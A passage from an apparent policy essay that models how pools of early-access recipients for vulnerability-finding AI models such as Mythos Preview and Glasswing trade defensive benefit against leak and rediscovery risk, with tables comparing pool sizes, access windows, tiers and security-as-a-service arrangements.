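His reason is legal, but the policy also has security advantages. It leaves no recipients who could leak a finding or face a government demand for it, and nobody has to judge which companies deserve a warning. The rule is also easy to apply to thousands of flaws a year.

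This approach hurts everyone who doesn't run the newest kernel, because the fix is public from the first day while distributions still have to prepare and test their own versions. Shepherd (2026), in *Precise disclosure contents for copyfail*, disputes Kroah-Hartman's view that the team's role ends once a fix is in the main kernel code. Maintainers can try to protect users by describing fixes vaguely. Willy Tarreau, who had predicted the end of embargoes months earlier, says he does this in a discussion that *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Greg KH, 2026) continues. Yves-Alexis Perez replied that vague descriptions also hide fixes from the people who package the software, who then miss some of them. Dirty Frag showed that outsiders can recognize a security fix anyway.

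The leak risk alone doesn't justify giving no notice. Even at a leak rate of 0.02 a year, a week's notice to linux-distros carries only a 1% risk. It is worth giving if the preparation it allows prevents more than 1% of the harm that a leak would do. A week to prepare an update for millions of machines should easily pass that test, unless the public fix has already given the flaw away. (The rule binds only the kernel team. The researcher who found a flaw can still warn the distributions, as Kim did with Dirty Frag.)

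### A rule for admitting one more recipient

The same comparison of benefit and harm works for any pool. Let Λ be the expected number of leaks from all the existing recipients over the window, and let L be the harm of a leak. Suppose that only the first leak does harm. The expected harm is then L × (1 − exp(−Λ)). A new recipient with leak rate λ adds λT to Λ, which raises the expected harm by

L × exp(−Λ) × (1 − exp(−λT))

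When λT is small, the last factor is close to λT. The developer should therefore admit the recipient if its benefit is greater than

λTL × exp(−Λ)

Here λTL is the expected harm from the recipient if it were the only one, and exp(−Λ) is the chance that nobody else leaks. The second factor is included because a recipient's leak does no extra harm if someone else leaks too.

Suppose L is 100 and λT is 0.01, which is half a year at the higher leak rate of 0.02. The first 20 recipients are worth 5 each, perhaps because they maintain widely used software, and the rest are worth 0.5 each.

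| Recipients | Total benefit | Expected harm | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 18 | 82 |
| 69 | 124.5 | 50 | 75 |
| 129 | 154.5 | 72 | 82 |
| 200 | 190 | 86 | 104 |

The minimum benefit for admission starts at 1 and falls to 0.82 once 20 recipients are in. The next applicant would bring a benefit of only 0.5, so the developer turns it away. But if the pool kept growing, the minimum would drop below 0.5 after the 69th recipient, and every addition from then on would help. A middle-sized pool is therefore the worst of the three, and an expansion that stops before 129 recipients leaves the developer worse off than staying at 20.

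A developer that considers applicants one at a time would stop at 20 and miss the better result at 200, so it should also consider them in batches. The 180 extra recipients add 90 to the benefit and 68 to the expected harm, so admitting them all is worthwhile even though admitting only the first of them is not.

### When the rule gives the wrong answer

The large pool is the better choice in this example because a leak is likely anyway, so adding recipients can't do much more damage. That reasoning assumes that L stays the same as the pool grows and that later leaks are harmless. Both assumptions are doubtful for Glasswing, where partners hold different findings.

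If every leak causes harm of 100, the expected harm is L × Λ and the minimum benefit needed for admission stays at 1. The table compares this case with the original one and adds a third case with a tenth of the leak rate.

| Recipients | Net benefit if only the first leak does harm | If every leak does the same harm | If only the first does harm and λT is 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82 | 80 | 98 |
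| 69 | 75 | 56 | 118 |
| 200 | 104 | −10 | 172 |

The small pool is now the best choice if leaks are frequent and each does new harm. A much smaller change in the assumptions is enough to reverse the original result. If a fifth of L recurs with every leak, the pools of 20 and 200 are about equally good. They are also about equally good if only the first leak does harm but L is 25% larger in the pool of 200, for example because more recipients have found more flaws. L could also shrink as recipients patch their software, but the many open findings in Anthropic's public ledger suggest they are patching slowly.

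The benefits may overlap too, since two banks that scan the same library will find many of the same flaws. If the extra recipients are worth less than about 0.38 each instead of 0.5, the pool of 20 is again the better choice. At the lower leak rate, the minimum benefit never exceeds 0.1 and the program should admit everyone, so reducing the leak rate does more to justify a broad program than arguing about its size.

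The factor exp(−Λ) also has the awkward consequence that a leakier pool justifies a lower standard for newcomers. A developer can partly avoid this by checking for leaks. If it were certain that none had happened so far, it would count only the leaks it still expects, and the minimum benefit would rise. If access is hosted, the developer can also shut off a stolen account, after which another leak could again do harm.

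### Rediscovery as a competing risk

Secrecy also ends when an outsider finds the same flaw. Let A be the pool's total leak rate per year and D the rate at which outsiders rediscover a given flaw. If the two are independent and constant, the chance that a leak comes first is

A/(A + D)

With an average of one leak and three rediscoveries a year, a leak comes first a quarter of the time. The chance that outsiders learn of the flaw within half a year is 1 − exp(−4 × 0.5), or 86%. Preventing every leak would lower that chance to 78%. Halving the window to three months, without preventing any leaks, would lower it to 63%. When rediscovery is fast, patching sooner reduces the risk more than preventing every leak.

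Rediscovery also lowers the minimum benefit for admission, which becomes λTL × exp(−Λ − DT). With three rediscoveries a year and a half-year window, the extra factor, exp(−DT), is 0.22. In the earlier example, even the first recipient would need a benefit of only 0.22, so the program should admit all 200. But rediscovery also shortens everyone's head start, which probably reduces the benefits.

The PHP flaw and the kernel developers' duplicate reports suggest rates well above three a year for some flaws. But these cases can't give an average, because it isn't news when only one team finds a flaw. Also, the known rediscoverers were defenders, who report what they find, whereas D should count only outsiders who would attack or publish.

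Other evidence suggests that attackers rediscover flaws more slowly while they lack the newest model. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) cites the case of Mozilla, which used Mythos Preview to help find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser, roughly ten times as many as with the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla may have searched harder with Mythos Preview, but an attacker with the older model would probably have missed most of the 271.

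D is therefore likely to be low at the start of a window and to jump when rival developers release comparable models. A leak does the most damage in the early months, when few outsiders could have found the flaws on their own. This favors a small group at first and a broader one later. A leak can also expose a whole list of flaws at once, while outsiders rediscover them one by one.

### A game about the length of the head start

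*The Oracle's Gambit* examines how long defenders should have exclusive access to a new model, using a game between an AI developer, a defender and an attacker. The developer moves first by choosing an exclusive-access window of up to 48 weeks. During this window, the defender has the new model and the attacker has to use the previous one. The developer can also release the model to both immediately, or to neither.

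The two sides then race over the same flaws. Each week a player tries one step, which succeeds with a probability that depends on its model. The attacker must find the flaw and write an exploit, but once a patch is out, it can study the patch instead. The defender must find the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users take nine more weeks to install everywhere. Every attack does damage in proportion to the share of users without the patch.

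| Step | Weekly chance of success with Opus 4.6 | With Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | 22% | 31% |
| Write an exploit | 14% | 26% |
| Write a patch | 24% | 31% |
| Test the patch | 29% | 37% |

A step with a 31% chance of success each week takes 1/0.31, or 3.2, weeks on average. When both sides have Mythos Preview, the attacker needs about 7 weeks to build a working exploit and the defender needs about 10 to ship a patch. If the attacker has only Opus 4.6, it needs nearly 12 weeks, and the defender usually finishes first. The main result of Landolt and colleagues is that the defender gains little when both sides get a better model, because shipping a patch takes longer than building an exploit, but gains a lot when only the defender has it.

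The developer's payoff is the defender's result minus 0.05 for each week of delay. For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, with two flaws, the best window is 24 weeks. Compared with immediate public release, it improves the defender's result from −13.2 to about −9.7 and makes attacks a fifth less frequent. For Glasswing, a 24-week window starting at launch would have ended on 22 September.

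The direction of this result is more believable than the number. Nobody has measured the success rates, which GPT-5.1 estimated by playing five security experts and reading benchmark results. When Landolt and colleagues varied the rates within the experts' disagreement, some early-access window remained the best choice in 80% to 95% of trials. But the best window falls to 12 weeks with one flaw instead of two, and Glasswing's partners have tens of thousands of flaws. The researchers also chose the penalty for delay from the range where neither extreme wins, and they say the model doesn't identify a precise duration.

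Two larger gaps limit what the game can show about pool size. It represents all defenders as a single player, so it can't compare 50 recipients with 200. It also leaves out leaks and rival developers, so the attacker gains nothing from the new model before the window closes. In reality, the forum group had access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it.

### Adding leaks to the head start

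Leaks shorten the head start. Suppose the pool leaks access at a total rate of A per year, and the first leak gives attackers the model for good. For a window of W years, the expected time before attackers have it is

(1 − exp(−AW))/A

Commey's model makes it possible to add the defenders' speed. A head start is useful only if a defender puts protection in place before attackers get a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at rate μ and attackers find substitutes at rate s, the chance of this is

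μ/(μ + s) × (1 − exp(−(μ + s)W))

In the illustrative case, μ is 2.5 a year, or about one deployment every five months, and s is 0.95. Commey notes that the mathematical model omits leaks from the selected recipients. Adding A to s accounts for such leaks, since they give attackers another way to get the AI model. The table applies both formulas to the 24-week window.

| Pool | Leak rate per recipient | Expected weeks of head start | Chance that a recipient is protected in time |
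|---|---|---|---|
| Any size | 0 | 24 | 58% |
| 50 | 0.002 | 23 | 57% |
| 200 | 0.002 | 22 | 54% |
| 50 | 0.02 | 19 | 49% |
| 200 | 0.02 | 11 | 32% |

Quadrupling the pool shortens the head start by less than two weeks at the lower leak rate and by eight weeks at the higher one. Even at the higher rate, the larger pool protects about 65 recipients in time, compared with 24 for the smaller pool. This is a strong argument for broad programs, but the count leaves out people outside the pool, who get no protection and face attackers with a better model sooner.

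Leaks also make a long window less attractive, because an extra week helps only if no leak has happened yet. With 200 recipients at the higher leak rate, the chance of no leak after 24 weeks is 16%, so the next week's benefit in a leak-free world would have to be more than six times its downside. The best window must therefore be shorter than the one in *The Oracle's Gambit*, but how much shorter depends on the leak rate.

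The result changes again if the developer can switch off access. The April incident exposed Mythos Preview for about two weeks. If every leak lasts that long, 200 recipients at the higher rate would cause an average of 1.8 leaks over the 24 weeks and shorten the head start by fewer than four weeks instead of 13. Fast detection would preserve slightly more of the head start than cutting the pool from 200 to 50, without excluding any defenders, but intruders would still keep the findings they collected during those two weeks.

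### Staged notice and tiers

A developer can vary what access each recipient gets and for how long. With staged notice, those who write patches start first and others join later. With tiers, everyone can start together, but most get a less dangerous version. The next table applies both arrangements to the earlier example, with λT at 0.01 for a full window. It assumes that the 180 less valuable recipients lose half their benefit under either arrangement. They join for the last quarter of the window in the staged version, and a leak from the lower tier causes a harm of 20 instead of 100 in the tiered version.

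| Arrangement | Net benefit if only the first leak does harm | If every leak does the same harm |
|---|---|---|
| 20 recipients only | 82 | 80 |
| All 200 with full access from the start | 104 | −10 |
| 20 from the start, 180 for the last quarter | 97 | 80 |
| 20 with full access, 180 in a lower tier | 110 | 89 |

(In the tiered row, the first leak from each tier does harm in the middle column.)

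Neither arrangement leads to the disastrous result that full access for all 200 can produce. Tiers do better than the small pool in both columns, which matters because a developer usually can't know in advance how much harm a second leak would do. The numbers are invented, but the reason tiers do better applies generally. People in the lower tier don't get the abilities that make a stolen account dangerous, and many of them, such as code reviewers and incident responders, don't need those abilities.

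Whether staging helps depends more on how quickly people can act. The last quarter of a half-year window is six and a half weeks, but the average time to fix a known flaw is nine weeks, according to industry data in *The Oracle's Gambit*. Large software makers, which tend to get notice first, are also likely to be among the fastest to fix flaws. A small utility that joins near the end might add to the risk of a leak without having time to benefit.

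Tiers fail if the developer puts people in the wrong one or can't see what they do. OpenAI warned in April that it may limit its more permissive models where it can't keep records of use, or where customers reach the models through another company's platform and OpenAI knows less about who they are. Large organizations sometimes want this kind of privacy, partly to protect their own findings.

### Defense as a service

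Many of the organizations that most need help are poor candidates for direct access. A water utility may be vital to a city and have no security staff, so giving it access would have a high potential benefit but also a high risk of a leak. A developer can instead give the model to a security company, which then defends the utility.

OpenAI already does this on a large scale. In September its partners announced more than 35 products and services that use its cybersecurity models. OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network* reports that Cloudflare uses the models to rank flaws that matter in live traffic and propose patches, and that CrowdStrike uses them to assess risks in customers' cloud systems. Customers get the results but never direct the models themselves. In a stricter version, the developer or a government agency would run the model and test other organizations' defenses on request, so only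 a few people would ever use it.

If ten security companies serve 100 customers each, ten organizations have the model instead of 1,000, so access can leak from far fewer places. But a leak at one company may expose the lists of findings for all 100 of its customers. If it does, the expected number of lists the companies expose each year is the annual leak rate per company multiplied by 1,000. That is two lists at a rate of 0.002 and 20 at 0.02. Spreading the customers across more companies makes each leak smaller but doesn't change the expected total. Customers can also leak their own lists, as they could with direct access.

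Providers are also tempting targets because they have access to their customers' systems. TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders* warns that the approach shifts oversight risk to providers. It cites a report by the security firm Guardz, in which abuse of remote management tools was the largest campaign against customers' computers and made up 26% of detections. Providers use these tools to maintain customers' computers, so an intruder who controls the tools may not need a list of flaws.

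A service therefore suits customers that couldn't keep an account secure, provided the security company is much more careful than they are. The developer can at least inspect ten companies more thoroughly than 1,000. It can also require them to delete each customer's findings after delivering the report, so that an intruder would get the current week's lists instead of a year's.
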